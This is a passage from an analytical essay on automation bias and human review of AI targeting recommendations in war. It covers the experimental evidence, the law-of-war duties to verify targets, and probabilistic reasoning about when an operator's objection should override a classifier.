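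In an experiment closer to military planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with automated help available, and tightened the time requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation more often under time pressure, but the researchers found no clear change in how they solved the problem. Participants were allocating weapons rather than judging whether the targets were right, so the experiment provides little evidence about wrong identifications.

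More time does not always improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting an AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. The researchers did not set how long people took, so those who already had doubts may have taken longer. Participants also tended to defer to wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people will check a machine more carefully because lives depend on it.

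### Pressure from a superior

None of these experiments included a superior who demanded faster decisions or made clear which answer was wanted. Unlike an on-screen timer, a superior can push for an attack and end a subordinate's career. In Gaza, officers said that commanders kept asking for more targets, and the commander of a strike cell may already have told headquarters that an attack is coming.

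The closest substitute for an order to hurry is an instruction from the experimenter. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that some researchers create time pressure by telling participants to emphasise speed instead of setting a time limit. But a participant can ignore that instruction with little consequence.

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in alternate blocks. Those who began without timers worked faster once the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers had gone. If reviewers behave the same way, they may not use the extra time a commander gives them after a hectic first week.

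Kahn and colleagues recognise that official procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. In some sessions, an officer could ask for a quota of targets or reveal the expected answer before the reviewer speaks. Researchers could then measure how many correct objections disappear, and whether reviewers change their minds or just keep quiet.

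### A robot as moral adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice over a longer period and in a more military setting. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on simulated command-and-control tasks, including checking targets and analysing threats. A humanoid robot acting as an intelligence officer assisted 41 of them, and a human in the same role assisted the other 21.

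At the end, the cadets had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an invented war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million. After each cadet made a first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. It then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died.

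The first piece of advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second piece of advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. About a third of all the cadets ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their first.

The cadets cited moral reasons for their choices more often than they cited trust in the assistant. Many said that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Few wrote that they had simply followed the advice, and some said they distrusted the robot's morals. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Even so, the robot changed about the same share of choices as the human did.

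The study had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked them again. All the cadets received the two pieces of advice in the same order. Most had initially leaned towards protecting civilians, so following the second piece meant moving back towards their original view. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between human and robot.

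The dilemma had no factually correct answer, unlike the question of whether an aircraft is hostile, so the result does not measure automation bias. It concerns how much harm to civilians is acceptable once the target is known, which is a different part of a decision to fire. Tossell and colleagues conclude that a system giving moral advice should present competing values together. A machine that presents only one side could influence approvals even if every fact it gives is correct.

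### From volunteers to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable group to study because junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later comparison with the cadets is evidence against this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. But cadets are also an imperfect substitute for crews. They have had military education, but most have never operated a weapon system under fire or used one system every day for a year.

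Training could make a crew more or less likely to rely on a machine's advice. The experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system and fire early. A single average for "military personnel" would not show such differences.

The advice in these tasks was also wrong much more often than a real system's advice should be. The robot's opinions were worthless, and Horowitz and Kahn's respondents received right or wrong advice at random. A crew whose software is nearly always right would probably follow it more often, and would usually be right to do so. The 58% from the drone task and the 8% from the aircraft task therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a real crew would accept a false positive.

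The effect of changing one condition can carry over better, because the researchers assigned people to the different versions of a task. The experiments give good reason to expect that people will defer to the machine more easily when they are uncertain, and that the order of the machine's and the person's answers matters when time is short. An armed force could test both with its own crews in simulators, using its own software and realistic error rates. The tests would also have to include fear and fatigue as far as a simulator can, since Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful.

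The experiments also did not test people who already knew something about the possible targets. Participants in the drone task had never visited the buildings, and those in the aircraft survey did not know which flights were due. When participants overruled the machine, they relied on the same brief image that it had supposedly analysed. A useful experiment would let some participants learn in advance that a building is a school, and then have the machine contradict them.

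## What law and military rules ask of the person who decides

In a war, unlike in the experiments, a person who follows a machine's wrong advice may break a rule, because the law of war covers how attackers must check a target and what they must do when in doubt. The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states, still obliges them to distinguish civilians from fighters and to verify their targets.

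### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar rule for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

A slight doubt is not enough to trigger the rule. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, write that lawyers generally agree that attackers don't need absolute certainty, but disagree about how much certainty is required. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applied only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the information reasonably available. It added that the rule did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A British commander could therefore lawfully act on a match that a stricter reading would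 rule out.

The US position moved closer to the Protocol in July 2023. Until then, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumed anyone to be a civilian. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. However, the Protocol protects anyone whose status remains in doubt after the checks, while under the manual, information that points to a lawful target, such as a face match, can overcome the presumption. Much therefore depends on how critically the commander examines the match.

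An operator who says "that is not him" can raise different legal questions, depending on who the man on the screen is. If he is a stranger, the file on the wanted man gives no reason to attack him, and the rule on doubt applies directly. If he is a different fighter, the attack would hit the wrong person, but Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no obvious breach of the law of war, because he too is a lawful target.

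The operator may also mean that the system has matched the face correctly but the man has left the armed group. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that armies may use face recognition to attack people who once fought and no longer pose a threat, which would be unlawful punishment. If a civilian joins the fighting only now and then, the law allows an attack on him only while he is taking part, so matching his face hardly matters.

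### What counts as a feasible check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain and several other states read "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

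The Pentagon has long been sceptical of the word "everything". According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, its revised manual refers only to taking feasible precautions. With this shorter wording, a commander could argue that a reasonable set of checks was enough even if another check was possible.

The duty to check a target concerns effort rather than results, so a commander who checked properly may have complied even if the attack killed a civilian. Skipping an easy check breaches the duty even if the person hit was a fighter. Rosenzweig and Pacholska add that an army could breach its duty of care by using software that is too unreliable, and that an attack on a false positive would then be indiscriminate.

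By that argument, the threshold also has legal weight. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold at 80%, while Amazon recommended 95% for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska knew of no public information about the thresholds armies use on the battlefield, so outsiders can't judge whether those are high enough.

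### The operator objects and the commander holds to the deadline

The operator in the earlier example, who doubts a match that scored 0.9 and has four minutes to judge it, should report the doubt at once and give grounds that the commander can check, such as "I saw this man every day for a year, and he is the pharmacist".

The objection is part of the information the commander must assess. The commander must ask how the operator knows, compare the answer with the evidence behind the match, and order whatever further checks are feasible, such as a second camera angle or a call to someone else who knows the district. The commander's rank is not evidence of who the man is, but the commander may lawfully decide that the operator is mistaken, for example because the operator has never met the target and a separate source has just placed the target there.

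If serious doubt remains, the commander must cancel or postpone the attack. Rosenzweig and Pacholska reach much the same conclusion for cases where the threat is not immediate and another opportunity is likely. They accept that the army may then lose a lawful target.

The commander may order the strike anyway. Soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as an order to kill someone they know is a civilian. An operator who only suspects a mistake is in a weaker position, because the commander may have information the operator lacks and the order may be lawful. The Protocol does not give the operator a veto based on suspicion alone, but the operator can repeat the objection, ask for a military lawyer and ask someone to record the exchange.

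But fresh evidence can trigger the duty to cancel or suspend the attack, for example if the man turns towards the camera and is plainly somebody else. The 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) places this duty primarily on the people carrying out the attack. An operator who can still stop the weapon should do so without waiting for permission.

### When lack of time excuses a missing check

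Whether a check is feasible depends partly on the time available, so the law did not require the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to make enquiries they had no time for. But a shortage of time at the end excuses only those who could not have made the check earlier. Article 57 also applies to planners, and the people who sent that battery to war without its communications equipment had much more time than the crew.

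Article 57 has no separate rule for deadlines that commanders set themselves. A commander who wants a certain number of targets a day can argue that military considerations count, that speed may shorten the war, and that time spent on one file is taken from others. The argument has some force because no army has unlimited analysts. But if every deadline counted as an excuse, a commander could make any check unfeasible by setting a short one, and the duty to verify would mean very little.

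The better reading is that a commander who relies on a self-imposed deadline must justify the deadline too, by showing what would have been lost by waiting. This is easier when the target is a launcher about to drive off than when it is a junior militant asleep at home or a building like the school in Minab.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that there is very little case law on mistaken attacks, and when they wrote they were waiting for the European Court of Human Rights to rule on one. In July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and found no evidence of the precautions needed to identify the target accurately. The ruling supports the duty to verify, but the case did not involve a reviewer working to a deadline set by a superior.

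Militaries usually investigate themselves, and they tend to be lenient in judging what was feasible. The Air Force inspector general, for instance, found no violation in the 2021 Kabul strike, although there had been hours to make enquiries before it.

### Whether a face match needs a human check at all

Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare two operations. In one, a drone confirms a wanted man's face and a commander on the ground orders soldiers to kill him. In the other, an armed drone confirms the face and attacks by itself. If the soldiers act on the match at once, without further confirmation, the two cases are legally the same, because a person adds protection only by checking the match.

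They also argue that the law does not always require such a check. Software, unlike soldiers, doesn't get tired or frightened. They give 97.53% as the human accuracy rate for recognising faces, and conclude that a human check seems unnecessary if the software's rate is higher and the pictures are good, especially when timing is crucial. For now, though, they think poor conditions in the field make a person the main safeguard, and probably the only one.

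The comparison is sound in principle, but the number is too weak a basis for it. The number comes from a 2017 trade-press article about a company's software, and human accuracy varies enormously with the pictures and with whether the person knows the face. A legal test based on one human average would give too little weight to the judgement of the pharmacist's neighbour and too much to that of an analyst who has never seen the pharmacist.

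A person can be useful without being more accurate than the software, because an independent human judgement can add to the software's, as it did in Phillips and colleagues' study. If such a second opinion is available in time, there seems to be no reason not to count it as a feasible check.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

A commander who orders an attack on someone known to be a civilian commits a war crime, and an operator who knowingly carries out the order can be guilty too. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an operator can use superior orders as a defence to a war crime charge only if the operator had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

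Most of the strikes in the earlier cases were probably mistakes, which are much harder to prosecute. Crootof argues that people should be criminally liable for an act of war only if they acted wilfully, and that a state is responsible only if it has broken international law. She points out that these standards leave the victims of accidents with no remedy, and proposes separate mechanisms to compensate them, which would also give armed forces a reason to prevent further accidents.

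An operator's objection can affect how much responsibility the commander bears. A commander who heard no objection can say that the match looked sound, but one who was told "I know that man, and he is a civilian" has to explain why the attack went ahead, provided that someone recorded the warning.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The weapon systems it covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

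The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have said that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that it need not include approving each shot. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch a weapon on. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from that review, including those that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

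The directive covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It therefore applies to a weapon that suggests targets to an operator. Software like Maven is not itself a weapon, but it can propose a building as a target, and staff can then pass the coordinates to a ship that fires an ordinary missile. On the usual reading, the directive governs little of the software's part in that sequence, though the law of war covers all of it. Even where the directive applies, it sets no minimum time for an operator to think.

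Contract terms that OpenAI published at the end of February 2026 still cited the 2023 version of the directive. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though the department must tell Congress about changes. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Crootof recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic's model Claude a supply chain risk when the company told it that Claude was not reliable enough for use in such weapons. She takes this as a sign that the department's leaders have little interest in using AI responsibly.

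### Automation bias in international texts

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system wrongly. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

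A UN group of government experts (GGE) in Geneva has been working on rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls on states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also calls for understandable displays and for training in what the weapons can and cannot do, and includes the principle that people and states cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

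The draft only recommended the measure on automation bias, in a list separate from states' legal obligations. In its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to remove the wording that separated the two and to negotiate a binding treaty. In August, the ICRC (2026) supported the requirement for human judgement and control and the practical measures attached to it. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to keep the references to preventing bias.

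The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described a broad range of measures to reduce risks but did not mention automation bias by name. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

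The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system matters more when an operator disputes a match. The final report defines such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Lavender and Maven propose targets for people to approve, so on a plain reading they fall outside the definition. Yet automation bias is most likely to matter with these systems, because the approval is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. The definition also separates Rosenzweig and Pacholska's two drone operations, even though they see no legal difference between them when the soldiers simply act on the match.

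In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari suggests that the definition of these weapons could cover some decision-support software. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. The definition also depends on what the parts can do together. Read literally, it could include a sensor or an analysis program that sometimes feeds data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review that program's legality as they would a weapon's. The chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari is unsure whether anyone intended the wider reading.

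### The decision of 21 November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and have not committed to making it binding.

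Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The states still have to settle what human control requires in practice and how far the rules extend to software that only recommends targets. An operator reviewing matches in 2027 will therefore work under the same international law as in 2026.

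### Enforcing the existing law or adding to it

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Austria answered that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska also think the existing law is adequate, because its rules do not depend on the technology. They focus on how an army uses face recognition. Crootof similarly thinks the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment. Much in the earlier cases supports these views. The duty to do everything feasible already prohibits a 20-second check when more time is available, and a second rule against the same conduct would not help if nobody enforced either.

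An officer under pressure can't easily use the word "feasible" in an argument with a superior. Andersin concludes that armies should ensure enough time to verify the targets an algorithm generates, and that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems. If armies set a minimum time for verification, an operator could say that the check had two minutes left, which is easier than accusing a commander of breaking the law.

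No single minimum review time could cover every case. Three minutes would have been useless to the Patriot crew, so the rule would need an exception for immediate threats, which commanders might apply too broadly. For planned targets the burden could be small, as the staffing figures for Lavender suggest. But a reviewer with nothing to examine may wait until the time is up, so the rule would also have to give reviewers access to the underlying evidence.

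The experts' draft of December 2025 instead included measures for autonomous weapons that limit how long an operation can last and how many attacks a weapon can make on its own. A similar limit on how many targets one reviewer may approve in a shift would slow the pace without prescribing a time for each target.

Armies could also require a written reason for every approval. A reason such as "male voice" would look weak beside a name, and an investigator could later see who had relied on it. The same record could hold objections and the commander's answers, so that the next shift would know about an operator's doubts. Reviewers in a hurry would probably start pasting in a standard phrase, so someone would have to read a sample and send back the uninformative entries. The record would protect civilians better if that person did not answer to the commander who set the deadline.

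## When a person's judgement should prevail over the classifier

The law of war requires a commander to consider an operator's objection to a match, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. By the 1950s psychologists were working on a similar problem, comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and they found that the formulas usually did better.

### Experts against formulas

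In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical models predicted the same outcomes, from academic success to violence. The models were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians ignored base rates when they discussed individual cases.

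Inconsistency is another reason human judgement can be less accurate. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only what its clinician had supplied, but it treated the same scores the same way every time. An operator who judges the same blurred face differently at the start and end of a shift is inconsistent in the same way as the clinicians.

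Later reviews found less one-sided results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods did somewhat better.

*Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, reports that the experts' training and experience made no measurable difference to the formulas' advantage across the 136 studies. The advantage was larger when the evidence included interviews. In the eight studies where the experts beat the formulas, the only consistent feature was that the experts had received more data.

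As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had got to know each candidate and could tell how they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

This does not prove that an army's software is better than its officers. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for using a formula, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances unlikely to change in ways that make the formula obsolete. Lavender seems to have fallen short of these conditions, since Israel knew little about junior militants and the definition of a Hamas operative kept changing.

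### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should overrule a formula when they know a rare but decisive fact that it leaves out. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would keep to the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but a broken leg means he almost certainly won't go.

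In targeting, the equivalent might be that the wanted man is already in a cell at the operator's own base, so the match must be wrong, whatever its score. The 2019 note about the Minab school described a fact of this kind, which was missing from the official database. Anyone who had confirmed it would have had to take the building off the target list.

People tend to think they have found a broken leg more often than they have. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. An operator who objects that a man "doesn't move like a fighter" has not found a broken leg, because many fighters move like anyone else. A commander can ask whether the software already had the information, and whether the fact, if true, would leave much doubt.

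### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They had expected to disagree when they began writing together, because Kahneman had spent much of his career finding errors in people's judgement, while Klein had studied experts who judged well. These included fire commanders who had no time to compare options and usually needed only the one that came to mind.

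Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later used the findings to train new nurses.

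In targeting, reliable cues are more common than feedback. Kahneman and Klein compare warfare to poker, in which a good move can still lose but reliably improves the odds. They also cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The same analyst may do both jobs, and may be very good at telling a missile launcher from a lorry in a satellite picture but no better than a novice at guessing whether the driver belongs to an armed group.

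A person who vetoes a strike on a man rarely finds out who he was, whereas one looking for launchers can sometimes check the answer against a later, clearer picture. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often seemed to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid, but was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. An army that recorded every man it killed as a militant would similarly mislead its analysts, because every approval would appear correct.

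Recognising a familiar person's face meets both conditions unusually well. A man's neighbour has seen him hundreds of times, and gets immediate feedback when he returns a greeting. This may partly explain why people recognise familiar faces so much better than strangers'. But these encounters give the neighbour no practice at judging whether the man has secretly joined an armed group.

An operator's confidence can't replace these conditions. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than how good it is, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make people very sure. The drone crews in Kabul watched one car for eight hours and seem to have become more confident in this way.

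### How far an objection should move the odds

If a commander has some idea of how reliable an operator is, the rules of probability show how much an objection should count. In the invented example of a system that screened 1,000,000 people, 74% of the 36,700 matches were right, which is odds of 2.78 to 1. Suppose an operator looks at one of these matches and says "not him". The new odds that the match is right are:

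old odds × (chance of saying "not him" when it is him / chance of saying "not him" when it isn't)

If the operator is right 95% of the time, whether or not the person is the target, the fraction is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds fall to about 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance that the match is right. If the operator is right 80% of the time, the fraction is 1/4 and the chance falls to 41%. If the operator is right 60% of the time, as might happen in a rush, it falls only to 65%.

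Real operators may make one kind of mistake more often than the other, so the table also includes one operator who objects too readily and another who seldom objects.

| Invented operator | Objects to right matches | Objects to wrong matches | Chance the match is right after an objection | Chance the match is right after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 5% | 95% | 13% | 98% |
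| Right 80% of the time | 20% | 80% | 41% | 92% |
| Right 60% of the time | 40% | 60% | 65% | 81% |
| Objects readily | 50% | 90% | 61% | 93% |
| Seldom objects | 2% | 30% | 16% | 80% |

The operator who objects readily catches 90% of the wrong matches, but also objects to so many right ones that an objection is only weak evidence of an error. The operator who seldom objects misses most of the wrong matches, so this person's silence is only weak support for a match. When this person does object, however, the commander should take it almost as seriously as an objection from the best operator in the table.

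How much weight an objection deserves also depends on how many of the matches on the list are right. If 92% are right, an objection from an operator who is right 80% of the time still leaves a 74% chance that the match is right. If only 21% are right, the same objection leaves about a 6% chance.

All these figures are valid only if the operator judged independently of the machine. An operator who saw the score first may have moved towards it, so agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Hiding the score helps, but a person and a program that examine the same blurred picture can still make the same mistake. The software's wrong matches also tend to look like the target, which makes them harder for people to reject.

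Suppose the best operator in the table rejects only 60% of these look-alikes and still objects to 5% of the right matches. If the operator objects to a match, the chance that it is right is then 19% instead of 13%. If the operator agrees, the chance that it is wrong is 13% instead of 2%. Shared errors can therefore make the operator's agreement much less reassuring while leaving a veto almost as useful as before.

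*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a formal model of human-AI teams that includes the correlation between human and machine errors. This correlation should be lower when the operator's knowledge comes from outside the picture. For example, an operator who attended the wanted man's funeral knows he is dead, so a camera angle that causes the software to misidentify someone as him is unlikely to mislead the operator too.

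### What each mistake costs

A commander also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Let *C*₁ be the cost of killing the wrong person, *C*₂ the cost of letting a true target go, and *p* the probability that the target is a true one. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*₁, because the attack is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Attacking is the less costly choice only if (1 − *p*)*C*₁ is smaller than *pC*₂, which is the same as:

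*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If killing the wrong person is as bad as letting a target go, the threshold for attack is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and a 74% match is too low even if no one objects.

Nobody can measure exactly how much worse it is to kill the wrong person than to miss a fighter, and many people would refuse to put a number on a life. But every approved attack implies an upper limit. A commander who attacks on a 74% match alone is treating killing the wrong person as less than 2.78 times as bad as missing a fighter.

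If the attack would also do harm *B* to bystanders, whoever the target is, the threshold rises and *p* has to exceed (*C*₁ + *B*) / (*C*₁ + *C*₂). Once *B* is as large as *C*₂, even complete certainty about the target does not justify the attack, so a better classifier would not help.

Commanders can often wait and check a match instead of attacking now or letting the man go for good. Suppose the loss from attacking the wrong man (*C*₁) is 9, the loss from letting the right man go (*C*₂) is 1, and the match has a 74% chance of being right. The expected loss is 2.34 for attacking now and 0.74 for letting him go. If one more day would establish who he is, and there is a one in ten chance that he disappears in that time, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.074.

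The threshold also shows why a veto needs less evidence than an override that starts an attack. If the threshold is still 90% (odds of 9 to 1) and the software's match has a 95% chance of being right (odds of 19 to 1), an objection has to cut the odds by a little more than half to stop the attack. An objection from an operator who is right 68% of the time is enough to do this.

If the software gives a man only a 5% chance of being a target but the operator insists that he is one, the odds would have to rise from 1:19 to 9:1, a factor of 171, to justify an attack. Only an operator who is right at least 99.4% of the time could justify it on judgement alone.

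This can reverse when the target may be an incoming missile. If letting a real missile through would be nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold for firing falls to a 10% probability that the target is a missile. To justify vetoing a classification that is 95% likely to be correct, a crew member would then need to be right 99.4% of the time. On Vincennes, either mistake could have killed many people, so neither the veto nor the attack had such a clear advantage.

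The 95% figure also has to be accurate. A Patriot crew in 2003 had no good reason to believe it for a track the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, because the classification criteria were very broad and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. If the classification was right only 5% of the time, the crew had reason to hold fire even if their threshold for firing was as low as 10%.

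### A rejected alarm and a unanimous mistake

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had to judge an alarm where a mistake could have done far more harm. Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported one missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

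Petrov had no inside information about American plans, so he relied mainly on what he knew about the machine when he overrode it. By his later accounts, he distrusted the system because it was new. He also expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but this was weak evidence at first because the missiles would still have been below the radar's horizon.

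The likelihood of an attack before the alarm also mattered. Suppose the chance that the United States would start a nuclear war that night with five missiles was one in a million. Even if the alarm was a thousand times more likely in a real attack than without one, the chance of an attack after the alarm would still be about one in a thousand.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though popular accounts often say he did. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. Moscow had a reason to play down its close call, but it is plausible that retaliation required confirmation.

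The details also depend heavily on interviews Petrov gave years later. He described a gut feeling as well as reasons, and said he had been only about half sure. People remember his decision because it was right. The same reasoning would have failed if Washington had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

Unlike Petrov, who had a reason to doubt his alarm, Ray Ramos had no warning that anything was wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet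 nearly blinded another.

The three reports may not have been independent. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time and the odds of an enemy at that spot start at 1 to 1. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the intercepts led the snipers to expect an enemy, and the gunners looked where the snipers told them to, the odds might be closer to 4 to 1, or 80%. The intercepts could have been accurate even if no enemy was at that spot, because enemy fighters can be closing in from somewhere else.

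Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions. But Ramos still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos believes AI can calculate probabilities but can't judge intent and context as a person can. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less clutter.

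The sea and sky have been less simple than that suggests, as the losses of Flight 655, the Tornado and Gettysburg's F/A-18 show. Ramos's own case is also awkward for the argument, because a trained leader with good sources made the mistake. It is better evidence for adding a source that can give a conflicting identification than for leaving the decision to a person.

A team can also try to create disagreement deliberately. In Klein's "premortem", members imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for juniors to voice doubts. Two minutes may be too long under fire, but it is short compared with the weeks or years that planned targets spend on a list.

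### What a person adds to an algorithm

The cases of Petrov and Ramos can't show how often people improve on algorithms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as accepting or rejecting a match, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.27.

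Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone, with an average effect size of −0.54. In one group of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

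*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to a language model that summarises intelligence than to face matching.

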